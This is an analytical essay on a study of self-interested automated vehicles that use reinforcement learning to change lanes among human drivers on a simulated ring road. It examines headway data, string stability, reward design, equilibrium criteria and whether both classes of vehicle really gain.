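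Automated trucks may have the opposite effect. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator study, found that people spent 28.5 per cent of their following time at short gaps when there were few automated trucks and 18.1 per cent when there were more. It attributes the difference to drivers' choices about whether to follow a truck and how closely, and advises against modelling the effect as a single adjustment for the type of vehicle ahead. If the same holds for cars, HA will change with the penetration rate.

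### The condition with measured headways

The next table applies the headway condition to these measurements, assuming equal numbers of AVs and HVs. The last column shows the change in road space when the two classes separate, compared with random order. The rows combine measurements from city streets and test tracks, so they are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

| Assumption | HH (s) | HA (s) | AH (s) | AA (s) | Bracket (s) | Road space if separated |
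|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-road experiment | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 | +0.25 | −4.8% |
| Same, but people follow AVs at 1.2 s | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.00 | −0.05 | +1.0% |
| ACC, people indifferent | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| ACC, people as in the Lyft data | 1.51 | 1.34 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −0.17 | +3.2% |
| Ring-road AVs, people as in the Lyft data | 1.51 | 1.34 | 1.25 | 1.00 | +0.08 | −1.6% |
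| CACC as tested, people as in the Lyft data | 1.51 | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.60 | +0.33 | −7.3% |

Today's ACC cars produce no surplus to share. If people also follow AVs more closely, separating them from AVs wastes space, and full mixing is the only equilibrium in the bargaining model. With the Lyft headways, the ring-road surplus would be two thirds smaller even if AVs behaved as Chen and colleagues assume. A working radio link changes the result, because AVs then save half a second behind one another, far more than the 0.17 seconds that people save behind AVs.

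The case for separation therefore applies to connected AVs in traffic where most HVs have no transmitter. Such traffic is plausible in the future, but no one has measured it yet.

### Short gaps and braking waves

All these calculations assume steady traffic. In real traffic, drivers brake, and the vehicles behind them brake in turn. A line of vehicles is string stable if this disturbance shrinks as it travels backwards, and string unstable if it grows. In an unstable line, one driver's light braking can bring cars further back to a halt.

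Whether a wave grows depends on the time gap between vehicles and on how quickly each one responds. In one of the simplest models that Korbmacher and colleagues analyse, a vehicle takes a time τ to adjust its speed to the gap ahead. The line of vehicles is string stable, meaning that waves do not grow as they travel along it, if the time gap T is at least 2τ. Vehicles with a τ of 0.6 seconds can therefore follow at 1.2 seconds without amplifying waves, but not at 1.0 seconds.

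The cars that Gunter and colleagues tested respond to two things. They accelerate by k₁ for each metre that the gap exceeds its target, and by k₂ for each metre per second that the car ahead is faster. If sensor delay is ignored, Korbmacher and colleagues' general condition for string stability becomes

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

For one of the sedans at its shortest setting, k₁ was 0.052, k₂ was 0.338 and T was 0.82 seconds, which makes the left side 0.59. With the same responsiveness, T would have to be about 2.5 seconds for the line to be stable. The longest setting raised T to 2.05 seconds but also made the car respond more weakly, so the left side rose only to 0.74. Sensor delay makes stability even harder to achieve.

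Gunter and colleagues found all seven car models string unstable at both settings, and confirmed the result on the road with seven of these sedans in a line behind a lead car. When the lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph, each follower braked harder than the one in front of it. The last dropped below 25 mph, and its ACC switched off. The fitted model had predicted a drop to only about 34 mph. Chen and colleagues cite these tests, along with work by Shang and Stern (2021), as evidence that AVs can destabilise traffic if their designers don't take care.

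Human drivers are unstable too. In a 2008 experiment, 22 cars on a circular track formed a traffic jam without any obstacle. Gunter and colleagues leave open whether ACC is better or worse than that. In an earlier test, reported in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found that moderate-sized platoons of cars with unstable ACC could still damp some disturbances. Korbmacher and colleagues think commercial ACC often does worse than people because manufacturers favour a smooth ride over a quick response. In *Commercial adaptive cruise control (ACC) and capacity drop at freeway bottlenecks*, Lapardhaja, Gong and colleagues (2025) point to its limited detection range and delayed reaction.

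Platoons of ACC cars are hard to keep together. When researchers drove seven of them in a line on public roads for almost 500 kilometres, other drivers kept cutting in, and strings of more than three or four cars became too unstable. In a 2014 comparison, the same four cars were string unstable with ACC but string stable with CACC, which adds a radio link.

However, a stable platoon doesn't help the HVs elsewhere on the road. In a 2018 experiment with 21 vehicles on a circular track, a single automated car that kept a long gap smoothed out most of the stop-and-go waves by driving among the human drivers and absorbing their braking. AVs like this one would interrupt a wave every few vehicles if they were spread evenly through traffic, but grouping them in a platoon would leave a long line of HVs in which waves could grow.

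*Optimal Formation of Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2020) studies this choice on a ring road and concludes that AVs may not need to form a platoon. *Cooperative Formation of Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2020) also considers spreading AVs evenly and questions the need for platoons. Its formations depend on central control, so they show what a planner might choose rather than what self-interested AVs would do.

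Capacity and stability can therefore require opposite arrangements. Connected AVs save the most road space by driving together at short gaps, but if they all move to their own lanes, the HVs lose any damping the AVs provided. The bargaining model omits this loss because it gives each class a fixed speed at a given density and does not include braking waves.

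## What "self-interested" means in the learned driving policy

The ring-road experiment includes much that the bargaining game leaves out. Its vehicles have length, brake and speed up, and change lanes one at a time. Chen and colleagues built it in SUMO, an open-source simulator that computes each vehicle's movement separately. They used reinforcement learning only for the AVs' lane changes and fixed everything else in advance.

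### The traffic and its fixed rules

The experiment covers four densities (25, 40, 55 and 70 vehicles per mile of lane) and three penetration rates (25, 50 and 75 per cent), which makes 12 scenarios. The road has three lanes of 1,000 metres, so it holds about 47 vehicles at the lowest density and about 130 at the highest. Each vehicle starts at a random position in a random lane. All vehicles are 5 metres long and have the same limits on acceleration and braking. Each vehicle's top speed is random, between 17.5 and 25 metres per second for HVs and between 21 and 30 for AVs.

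Both classes follow the vehicle ahead by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), with which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, reproduced jams recorded on German motorways. It sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed v and the gap s to the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

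Here v₀ is the vehicle's top speed, a its maximum acceleration and b its comfortable braking rate. The desired gap s* is the sum of a standstill distance s₀, a part that grows with speed through the time headway T, and a part that grows with Δv, the rate at which the vehicle is closing the gap. On an empty road the last term in the first equation vanishes and the vehicle accelerates until it reaches v₀. As the gap shrinks towards s*, that term grows and the vehicle slows down.

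T is a net headway, which vehicles keep exactly only when they are well below their top speed, v₀. In steady traffic the gap is (s₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)⁴), which widens as v approaches v₀. Ignoring s₀, an HV with a T of 1.5 seconds travelling at 15 metres per second keeps a headway of 1.6 seconds if its top speed is 25 metres per second, and 2.2 seconds if its top speed is 17.5.

Chen and colleagues set T for each pairing of vehicles, using the headways given earlier. An AV therefore can't learn to follow more closely or to open a gap for a merging car. Type sensitivity, the source of the cooperation surplus, is an input to the experiment.

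HVs follow SUMO's default lane-changing rules, known as LC2013. *Lane-Changing Model in SUMO* (Erdmann, 2014) describes four motives for changing lanes: following a route, helping others to change lanes, gaining speed and keeping right. A ring has no exits, so the first motive does not apply. The second probably does not either, because vehicles under these rules change lanes to help others mainly when those others must change lanes to stay on their route.

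Each vehicle keeps a running score to decide when to change lanes for speed. If the lane to the left is faster, the score rises at every step by the difference in speed divided by the speed of the left lane, and the vehicle moves left once the score passes 0.2. With 18 metres per second in the current lane and 20 on the left, the score rises by 0.1 a step, so the vehicle moves after three steps. The threshold for moving right is ten times as high, so the same gain in speed would lead to a move after about 20 steps. An HV also moves right without any gain in speed if it could drive there for a while without overtaking.

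### What the AVs learn

An AV's state is its own position, speed and lane, plus the position, speed, lane and type of every vehicle within 100 metres. That range covers about a fifth of the ring. The input has 200 numbers, enough for 39 neighbours, and passes through three layers of 256, 128 and 64 neurons. The network outputs one estimate for each of three actions: change left, change right or keep lane.

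The network's input does not include the AV's top speed. The recommended action is therefore the same for an AV that could reach 30 metres per second and one already at its limit, if both are in the same situation and travelling at the same speed.

The reward has two terms:

reward = w₁ × speed − w₂ × (1 if the AV changes lane, otherwise 0)

Chen and colleagues trained a new network for each of the 12 scenarios, over 2,000 episodes. In the first 30 episodes, the AVs acted at random and the network didn't change. The share of random actions then fell to about 37 per cent by episode 300 and under 2 per cent by episode 1,500, roughly when rewards levelled off. The researchers tested each network in ten simulations of 1,200 seconds with new random seeds. Each network was trained and tested on the same scenario, so it was never tested at a density or penetration rate that was absent from its training.

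Chen and colleagues give no values for the weights w₁ and w₂, the discount factor, or the interval between an AV's decisions, all of which matter for interpreting the results.

They also don't report whether they switched off the trained AVs' built-in lane changes. SUMO lets an outside program request lane changes and combines these requests with the vehicle's own. According to an email exchange between Hriday (2022) and Erdmann, vehicles change lanes only on request if their lane-change mode is set to 0 or 512. With another setting, the AVs may have made built-in lane changes as well as learned ones.

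### Is the lane-change penalty a private cost?

The label "self-interested" is accurate in that the reward contains no term for average speed, total flow or anyone else's delay. The lane-change penalty is harder to classify, because Chen and colleagues introduce it to account for how lane changes affect surrounding traffic. Their explanation of how the two classes come to cooperate also starts with this penalty, which makes AVs change lanes less often and so makes it easier for other vehicles to change.

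A lane-changing model called MOBIL helps to separate private costs from courtesy. A driver in this model changes lanes if

own gain > p × (loss to other drivers) + threshold

The gains and losses are in acceleration, and p is a politeness factor. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* (2009) explains that raising p from zero changes the driver's behaviour from purely egoistic to more cooperative. An egoist has a p of zero but may still have a threshold, because small gains aren't worth the effort of changing lanes.

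The ring-road penalty has the form of a threshold. An AV receives the same penalty for cutting in just ahead of another vehicle as for moving into an empty lane, whereas a courteous driver would distinguish between the two. Passengers might well find frequent lane changes uncomfortable, so a small penalty is compatible with self-interest.

A large penalty for weaving would remove the dilemma for self-interested drivers. In the two invented lane-keeping games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, no driver ever gains more than 5 mph by weaving, so a penalty worth more than 5 mph would make lane-keeping the better choice whatever the other driver did.

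The harm that lane changes do to other vehicles gives a rough scale for judging w₂. Suppose w₁ is 1 and an AV makes a decision every second, so that one unit of reward equals one metre of progress. In the Japanese recordings that Hou and colleagues analysed, a lane change set the vehicles behind back by about six metres in total. If w₂ were 6, the penalty would equal this average loss, and the AV would act much as an altruist would. At 0.5, the penalty would be a matter of comfort. At 20, with a discount factor of 0.9, the AV would leave its lane only for a lasting gain of more than 2 metres per second. Without the weights, readers cannot tell which of these cases the experiment represents.

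NCST's *Shaping Automated Vehicle Behaviors in Mixed Autonomy Traffic*, a project description from a transport research centre at the University of California, Davis, presents reinforcement learning as a way to steer traffic towards Pareto-efficiency. That is a reasonable aim for a designer, but a penalty the designer picks because it helps traffic as a whole may differ from the one passengers would pick for themselves.

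### One network for all AVs

The abstract of *Emergence of Collective Rationality in Mixed Autonomous Driving Systems*, a conference version of the research, describes the AVs as "distributedly trained", with no payments between them and no incentives for the system as a whole. Chen and colleagues also describe the training in the ring-road experiment as decentralised, with each AV pursuing its own reward. However, all the AVs share one network. The researchers assume that a single company owns them, an assumption that reduces the computation needed.

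AVs that share a network can still have different goals. For example, an AV might gain 2 metres per second by moving left while slowing each of the three AVs behind it by 1 metre per second.

- With its own network and its own reward, the AV would learn to move, because it gains 2.
- With a shared network and individual rewards, as in the experiment, it would also learn to move. The three slower AVs add their experience to the same network, but that lowers the estimated value of being in their position and leaves the value of moving left as it was.
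- If the reward were the total speed of the fleet, the AV would learn to stay, because the fleet loses 1.

The shared network therefore makes the AVs behave alike but doesn't make them altruistic. In the Stag Hunt, a driver who keeps to the lane while the other weaves is stuck at 40 mph, which discourages anyone from being the first to stop weaving. When all AVs run on one network, a policy change reaches them all at once, so a lone lane-keeper appears only when an AV acts at random. That could make the better equilibrium easier to reach than it would be for separate learners, which must each adapt to others that are still changing.

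Real motorways will have AVs from several manufacturers, which Chen and colleagues name as a subject for later work. They also propose federated learning, in which each AV trains on its own data and sends only the resulting network weights to a central computer. This would keep the data private, but AVs that then use the combined weights would again share one policy.

### The ring returns some of the benefit

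On an open motorway, an AV that joins a platoon mostly helps the vehicles behind it, because its own speed depends on the vehicles ahead, which its move doesn't affect. On a ring, the vehicles behind the AV are also ahead of it. If its move removes one surplus quarter-second gap from a congested lane of 25 vehicles, the whole lane, including the AV, can eventually go about 0.8 per cent faster.

Whether an AV learns from this effect depends on the missing discount factor. Treiber and colleagues put the speed of stop-and-go waves at about 15 km/h against the direction of travel, so an AV driving at 15 metres per second would meet a disturbance it had caused after about 52 seconds. If rewards lose 10 per cent of their value every second, a gain that far off counts for 0.4 per cent of its full value, but if they lose 1 per cent, it counts for 59 per cent. An AV that discounts future rewards slowly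 could therefore have a selfish reason to keep traffic in its lane flowing smoothly on a small ring, but not on a real road.

### Higher top speeds for AVs

Differences in top speed could also sort the traffic without any bargaining over road space. The next table applies the IDM to a road with only one class of vehicle. It gives every vehicle the average top speed of its class (21.25 metres per second for HVs and 25.5 for AVs) and assumes a standstill distance of 2 metres. The third column shows how fast AVs would go if they kept their shorter headways but had the HVs' top speed.

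| Density (vehicles per mile of lane) | HVs only (m/s) | AVs only, with HVs' top speed (m/s) | AVs only (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 24.2 |
| 40 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 21.9 |
| 55 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 18.6 |
| 70 | 10.3 | 14.1 | 14.9 |

AVs on their own are about 4.6 metres per second faster than HVs on their own at both the lowest and the highest density. Top speeds account for about four fifths of the difference at 25 vehicles per mile, while headways account for that share at 70. A shared gain in the densest scenarios would therefore be better evidence for the bargaining model than one in the lightest traffic, where AVs benefit just from getting away from slower vehicles.

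The keep-right rule strengthens this sorting. Suppose an HV and an AV each have the average top speed of their class, and for each the next vehicle in the lane to the right is 60 metres ahead, travelling at 17 metres per second. The HV could drive in that lane at its top speed for 14 seconds before catching up, and the AV for 7. Erdmann's formula divides this time by the vehicle's top speed, so the HV's tendency to move right builds up 2.4 times as fast as the AV's.

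In the baseline run, AVs have the same top speeds and follow the same keep-right rule as HVs. Top speeds alone therefore can't explain a gain over that run, though the learned policy may make better use of them than the built-in rules do. The keep-right rule could explain one, because training replaces it for the AVs but not for the HVs. Fast AVs could then stay in the middle and left lanes while HVs drift to the right, even if neither class responds to the other's headways.

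The rule also complicates the description of HVs as self-interested. Erdmann notes that clearing the overtaking lane could count as cooperative because it helps faster drivers, although traffic law requires it. SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes* lists this behavior among the default settings, and Chen and colleagues mention no change to them. So the HVs in the experiment follow fixed rules and never learn, and one of those rules has them clear the lane for others rather than simply pursue speed.

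### Reruns that would tell the explanations apart

Four changes to the experiment, made one at a time, would show what the gain depends on. The researchers would have to retrain the AVs after each change, and also repeat the baseline run if the change affects the vehicles themselves.

| Change | Meaning if the shared gain disappears |
|---|---|
| No lane-change penalty | Pursuing speed alone is not enough, and the penalty does part of the work |
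| A separate network for each AV | The gain depends on all AVs driving by one policy |
| Equal top speeds for both classes | The gain comes from sorting fast vehicles from slow ones |
| The same AV headway behind AVs and HVs | The gain comes from type sensitivity, as the bargaining model predicts |

Chen and colleagues report none of these. The first would be the easiest, since it only requires setting one penalty to zero. Testing values between zero and the original penalty would show how much courtesy the result depends on. *Enhancing Intelligent Vehicle Lane-Change Strategies* describes a similar experiment, in which learning vehicles face different penalties for unnecessary lane changes at several speed limits.

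Setting equal headways would test the theory most directly. If AVs kept one second behind every vehicle, the cooperation surplus would be zero and separating the classes would save no road space. Any remaining gain would have to come from something else, such as fewer lane changes or better use of the AVs' top speeds.

The wider project needs this kind of variation. According to TRAC's *Fostering Collective Rationality Among Self-Interested Agents*, an account of the grant by a transport research centre in Washington State, the core hypothesis is that collective rationality can emerge among self-interested agents "in broad scenarios". The 12 ring-road scenarios cover a broad range of densities and penetration rates, but all have the same form of reward, a shared network, faster AVs and the same four headways.

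## Whether both kinds of vehicle gain: the ring-road results

Chen and colleagues judge the trained AVs by the average speed of each class of vehicle. Both classes should drive at least as fast as in the baseline run, where the AVs change lanes by the simulator's built-in rules. HVs meet this standard in all 12 scenarios if a shortfall of about 1 per cent is allowed, but AVs do so only if the allowance is raised to 4 per cent. In some scenarios, therefore, the AVs learned to drive in a way that made them slower than in the baseline run.

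### Measuring speed and flow on the ring

Each scenario has ten test runs of 1,200 seconds. Vehicles enter the road during the first 100 seconds, and the researchers take their data from the 600 seconds after traffic becomes steady. In one run, with 40 vehicles per mile of lane and 75 per cent AVs, traffic was steady by 451 seconds. At 18 metres per second, each vehicle would have driven about 8 kilometres by then, and the comparison excludes any loss from the sorting over that distance.

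The researchers calculate speeds and flows from the vehicles' paths using definitions that Leslie Edie published in 1963. They divide the ring into four 250-metre sections and time into 8-second periods, so one section over one period has an "area" of 2,000 metre-seconds. Flow is the total distance vehicles travel within that area, divided by the area, and density is the total time they spend in it, divided by the area.

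These measurements are coarse. A vehicle that stays in a section for the full 8 seconds at 15 metres per second covers 120 metres, which adds 216 vehicles an hour to the measured flow, or 72 in each of the three lanes. Chen and colleagues report gains in maximum flow of between 90 and 130 vehicles an hour per lane, so each gain is equivalent to adding fewer than two vehicles to one section.

### Steady traffic and equilibrium

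Collective rationality requires an equilibrium, but it is not obvious when a simulation of moving vehicles reaches one. Chen and colleagues therefore divide speeds and spacings by their respective averages and count the traffic as being in a Nash equilibrium once the resulting speeds vary by less than 0.2 and spacings by less than 0.35 for at least 20 seconds.

They give these limits in metres per second and metres, but the limits only make sense as fractions of the average. At 15 metres per second, an HV keeps 22.5 metres behind the vehicle ahead and an AV in a platoon keeps 15, so spacings in a mixed stream could never agree to within 0.35 metres. As fractions, the limits are loose. With equal numbers of both classes on an empty road, the differences in top speed alone would make speeds vary by about 14 per cent, which the limits allow.

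Chen and colleagues call this a relaxed criterion and note that vehicles keep changing lanes after they meet it. A larger problem is that it measures how steady the traffic is, while a Nash equilibrium requires that no vehicle can gain by changing only its own behaviour. In the invented lane-keeping game, where a lone weaver gets 55 mph and two lane-keepers get 50, two cars programmed to keep their lanes would hold a steady speed even though either could go faster by weaving. Two weavers are in equilibrium in that game, but their traffic might never look steady.

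Even an equilibrium can be a poor outcome, as in the Stag Hunt. *Collaboration Between the City and Machine Learning Community is Crucial* (2025) describes the same problem for 22 simulated drivers choosing between two routes. There are two stable outcomes, and only one minimises total travel time.

The training offers some indirect evidence of equilibrium. If the network's estimates of each action's value were accurate, no AV could improve its reward by choosing differently. Rewards levelled off after about 1,500 episodes, possibly because the estimates had become accurate, but a shrinking learning rate could also explain it. Chen and colleagues repeatedly multiply the learning rate by 0.99 during training. If they do so after every episode, the rate at episode 1,500 is less than a millionth of its initial value, and the network would have stopped changing whether or not it had found a good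 policy.

### Letting one AV deviate

Game theorists have a direct test for this. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a description of software for research on games, defines a player's incentive to deviate as

incentive = (reward from the best response to the others) − (current reward)

where the other players' policies stay fixed. In a Nash equilibrium every player's incentive is zero. If no player's incentive exceeds some small number ε, the players are in an approximate equilibrium, and ε measures how good the approximation is.

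Nobody can calculate the best response exactly on a road full of vehicles, but a program can learn one. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains that once the other policies are fixed, a single learner faces an environment with fixed rules, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. *NashPG* (2025) uses this method for games too large for exact calculation, training a new opponent for 10,000 updates against the finished policy. Both papers study games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but the definition in *OpenSpiel* covers any number of players and any payoffs.

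At 40 vehicles per mile of lane, with equal numbers of both classes, the ring road has about 37 AVs. The researchers would freeze the network for 36 of them and train a new one for the last AV. If that AV earned clearly more reward than before, the traffic was not in equilibrium. If it did not, the result would be weaker evidence of equilibrium, because the new network might have missed a better policy.

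The test would be worth running with two rewards. The original reward would show whether the AVs had learned to do what Chen and colleagues trained them to do. A reward for speed alone, with no lane-change penalty, would show whether an AV optimising only for speed would keep to the learned policy. The test should also cover a range of top speeds for the AV, since one that can reach 30 metres per second has more to gain from overtaking than one limited to 21.

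Chen and colleagues report no test of this kind, and Zhou and colleagues state that their analysis of the later bargaining trials does not directly establish Nash equilibria either.

### The speed test and its tolerance

The second requirement is efficiency. Chen and colleagues call a scenario Pareto-efficient if each class is at least as fast as in the baseline run, within a tolerance τ:

speed with trained AVs ≥ (1 − τ) × speed in the baseline run

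(Their text has τ in place of 1 − τ, but they describe τ = 0 as the strict case.)

When τ is zero, this tests for a Pareto improvement, or at least for the absence of a loss. A comparison with one baseline cannot establish Pareto efficiency, a stronger property that rules out any further improvement.

Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, trained selfish AVs to choose routes using a form of deep Q-learning in which each AV learns separately. At the end of training, trips took an average of 64.1 seconds for AVs and 70.3 for human drivers. When the AVs' reward also counted the delay they caused one another, both groups' trips took less time, averaging 56.8 seconds for AVs and 50.9 for human drivers.

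On the ring road, HVs pass in every scenario once τ is 1 per cent, a loss of at most 0.15 mph. Both classes pass in every scenario only once τ is 4 per cent, a loss of up to 1.5 mph, so the failures between those two tolerances must all be by AVs.

The two figures for the AVs also imply that the largest loss occurred in traffic lighter than 70 vehicles per mile of lane. If 1.5 mph is no more than 4 per cent of the baseline speed, that speed was at least 37.5 mph, or 16.8 metres per second. At 70 vehicles per mile, even a road with only AVs would move at about 14.9 metres per second. A larger loss in lighter traffic is plausible, since a fast AV has more chances to overtake there and the penalty discourages it from taking them.

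### Are the losses acceptable?

Chen and colleagues give several reasons for treating all 12 scenarios as successes. Traffic is random and never fully settles, which makes exact comparisons difficult. They attribute the loss of speed to the "slight heterogeneity" that outside control introduces into a closed ring, and they consider a loss of 1.5 mph minor.

Randomness could explain some of the AVs' loss of speed, because each run draws new top speeds for them. The scenario with the lightest traffic and the fewest AVs has only 12 of them. If the trained and baseline runs used different seeds and every AV drove at its top speed, the random draw would typically shift the AVs' average speed over ten runs by 0.75 mph. A loss of 1.5 mph is only twice that, and one such result among 12 scenarios would not be very surprising. But with 56 AVs, as in the scenario with 40 vehicles per mile and 75 per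 cent AVs, the typical shift is 0.35 mph, and a loss of 1.5 mph would be hard to attribute to differences in top speeds.

Running the baseline twice with different seeds would show how much difference chance makes, including through braking waves. That difference would be a natural value for τ. Chen and colleagues instead raise τ until every scenario passes, and they give no margins of error for the speeds.

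The argument from heterogeneity is less convincing because the outside control is the learned lane-changing policy, which the experiment is meant to evaluate. If the policy makes AVs slower, that is a result and can't be set aside as a disturbance.

A tolerance of 4 per cent is nearly as large as the whole effect that the theory predicts. For equal numbers of both classes with the ring-road headways, complete separation would make each class about 5 per cent faster. With this tolerance, a scenario counts as collective rationality whether AVs gain 4 per cent or lose 4 per cent.

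A loss for the AVs is also hard to reconcile with a theory of self-interest. In the bargaining game, a class that is slower than in fully mixed traffic will bid for more road and force the classes to mix. Similarly, the company that owns the AVs could switch off the learned policy and go back to the built-in rules. In the study of recorded traffic, Chen and colleagues' rule for the speeds of both classes allows no margin.

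The AVs may have learned to slow themselves down to avoid lane-change penalties, because they maximise speed minus the penalty. If the speed weight is 1 and an AV makes a decision every second, an AV that drives 1.5 mph slower loses about 40 points a minute. With a penalty of 10 points, it would still gain overall if the policy saved it more than four lane changes a minute. The AVs may also be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each responds sensibly to the others and all end up slower, or the training may have stopped at a poor policy. The deviation test would help identify the last case, because only then should an AV that retrains with the original reward find a clear improvement.

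*Emergence of Collective Rationality in Mixed Autonomous Driving Systems* claims more than these figures support. Its abstract says that self-interested agents "consistently achieve CR across diverse scenarios" (CR is collective rationality). On the ring road, this holds for HVs to within 1 per cent, but whether it holds for AVs depends on the tolerance used.

### The rise in maximum flow

The best evidence for a gain is the highest flow on the road, which was greater with trained AVs than in the baseline run at all three penetration rates, especially near the density at which congestion begins. The gains are between 4 and 6 per cent of 2,200 vehicles an hour, which Chen and colleagues take as the capacity of a lane in their study of recorded traffic.

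The next table compares the gains with two predictions. The third column assumes that gains are proportional to p(1−p), like the headway that separation saves, and is scaled so that its middle value matches the experiment. The last column gives the difference in maximum steady flow between random order and complete separation when all vehicles drive at the same speed. This calculation uses the simulated vehicles' car-following model, with the average top speeds and the 2-metre standstill distance assumed earlier.

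| Penetration rate | Reported gain (vehicles per hour per lane) | Proportional to p(1−p) | Calculated gain from separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90 | 98 | 42 |
| 50% | 130 | 130 | 65 |
| 75% | 98 | 98 | 60 |

The reported gains follow the p(1−p) rule closely, which is encouraging for the theory, but three numbers without margins of error are weak evidence. The rule also describes the headway saved, and the same saving adds more flow when headways are already short. The gain at 75 per cent should therefore be well above the gain at 25 per cent, as in the last column, but in the experiment it is only slightly higher. Many other explanations would also predict a peak in the middle. For example, if the gain came from AVs disturbing HVs less often, it would also vanish when only one class was on the road.

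The size of the gains is harder to reconcile with the theory. They are 1.6 to 2.1 times what complete separation would yield in this calculation, even though the classes on the ring never separated completely. Fewer lane changes and the AVs' higher top speeds may have contributed.

The measurement method may also have contributed. A 600-second window has 75 periods, so each run yields 300 measurements, and ten runs at each of four densities yield 12,000 for each penetration rate. Chen and colleagues don't explain whether the maximum is the single highest of these or an average of several. If it is the single highest, it depends on how unevenly vehicles are spread, because a tight platoon passing through a 250-metre section produces a very high flow there while the other sections are emptier. Learned driving that bunches AVs together could therefore raise the maximum without making any vehicle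 faster.

*Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of AVs that learn how closely to follow, avoids this problem by comparing average curves of flow against density. It also slants its measuring regions to match the movement of braking waves, so that traffic within each region is nearly steady.

On the ring, average flow rises and falls with average speed. If the AVs lose speed and the HVs gain none, average flow falls, even if maximum flow rises. The rise in maximum flow is therefore consistent with the AVs' losses, but only the average speeds show whether both classes gain.

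### Who gets the surplus

Chen and colleagues also estimate how the two classes divide the cooperation surplus. They build a benchmark version of the bargaining model that uses the four scaling parameters described earlier and predicts how fast each class would drive at a given density from the simulator's own car-following model. This leaves only the surplus split factor λ to estimate.

For every pair of HV and AV densities, they take each class's average speed in the simulation and subtract the speed that the benchmark predicts for a given λ. They then choose the λ between 0 and 1 that minimises

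sum over all pairs of densities of (c₁ × |error for HVs| + c₂ × |error for AVs|)²

where c₁ and c₂ are the weights of the two classes. The best value is 0.6484, which gives HVs 64.84 per cent of the surplus and AVs 35.16 per cent.

Chen and colleagues conclude that HVs benefit more, but a larger share of the surplus does not always mean a larger gain in speed. The next table gives the speed gains this split would produce in congested traffic if headways alone determined density.

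| Penetration rate | Surplus | Gain for HVs | Gain for AVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 5.4% | 4.4% |
| 75% | 4.0% | 8.1% | 2.2% |

When there are equal numbers of AVs and HVs, the split is close to the 60 per cent at which both classes gain equally. When AVs make up 25 per cent of vehicles, they gain more than twice as much as the HVs, despite getting barely a third of the surplus. Using a single λ for all mixtures favours whichever class is in the minority.

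Chen and colleagues suggest that the split arises because passengers in AVs already enjoy other benefits, such as free time and less stress, and so care less about gaining road space. This can't explain the split in the simulation, because the AVs' reward includes neither benefit and the HVs do not bargain at all. A simpler possibility is that the AVs' penalty makes them give up some chances to overtake.

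### Why the split cannot reveal a loss

The fit assumes what the experiment is supposed to test. When there is a surplus, the benchmark never predicts a speed below that of fully mixed traffic, so no permitted value of λ can describe a loss.

A λ of 0.6484 shows how the surplus is divided if both classes gain, but it is not evidence that they do. If half the vehicles were AVs and drove 4 per cent slower than in fully mixed traffic, they would have 36.6 per cent of the road, a little under their minimum of 38.1 per cent. If the HVs had the rest, they would have received 132 per cent of the surplus, giving a λ of 1.32, which the fit rules out. If the HVs were slower too, no λ would match, because the two classes together would be using less than the full width of the road.

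The fitting errors are large compared with the gains. The benchmark's predictions differ from the simulated speeds by an average of 3.50 for HVs and 2.70 for AVs. Chen and colleagues give no unit, but they measure the same kind of error in miles per hour in the study of recorded traffic. If fully mixed traffic moves at 30 mph and half the vehicles are AVs, the fitted split predicts gains of 1.6 mph for HVs and 1.3 mph for AVs. The average error is about twice the gain if it is in miles per hour, and between four and five times the gain if it is in metres per second.

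Changing λ from 0 to 1 would change the predicted speed of HVs by only 2.5 mph in this example. A fit can still find the right λ if the errors are random and cancel out over many densities. But if HVs are consistently faster than the benchmark predicts for some unrelated reason, such as the keep-right rule, the fitted λ will rise to compensate. In the study of recorded traffic, Chen and colleagues held out 30 per cent of the data to check the fitted value, but they report no such check for the ring road.

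They note that the total error grows equally fast on both sides of the best λ, and infer that HVs and AVs are about equally adaptable in sharing the surplus. This inference needs better support, because almost any smooth curve is symmetrical close to its lowest point.

### Comparing the simulation with the bargaining model

With λ fixed, Chen and colleagues compare the benchmark with the simulation. The benchmark's maps of speed and flow against the densities of the two vehicle classes look much like the simulation's. The researchers take this as a sign that the gains have a theoretical basis and are not a coincidence.

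The benchmark resembles the simulation partly because it uses the same car-following model and parameters, and because its λ comes from the data it is compared with. In both, speeds fall as density rises, and AVs are faster than HVs on equally crowded roads. A model without cooperation would also show speeds falling with density, as the equation for fully mixed traffic does for the baseline run.

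A stricter test would compare the trained AVs' speeds with two predictions, the common speed of fully mixed traffic and the two separate speeds of the bargaining model. If the errors were about the same size, the idea of a divided surplus would add little. Fitting λ at some densities and predicting speeds at others would make the test stricter still.

The maps of improvement over the baseline run are more informative, because subtracting the baseline removes most of what the two models share. Simulation and theory resemble each other less in these maps. Chen and colleagues mark by eye the areas where the two agree. For example, speeds improve at high AV densities in both, and in one pair of maps the line between improvement and no improvement runs through similar places. The paper gives no measure of agreement for the maps as a whole.

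In other areas the trained AVs reduced speed or flow, which the benchmark never predicts. Chen and colleagues attribute this to random variation in both sets of runs. If two average speeds each have an independent random error of 1 mph, their difference has an error of about 1.4 mph, so gains of 1 or 2 mph would be difficult to detect. But such noise is as likely to produce false gains as false losses, so it isn't a reason to discount only the losses.

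### Densities without a gain or without a test

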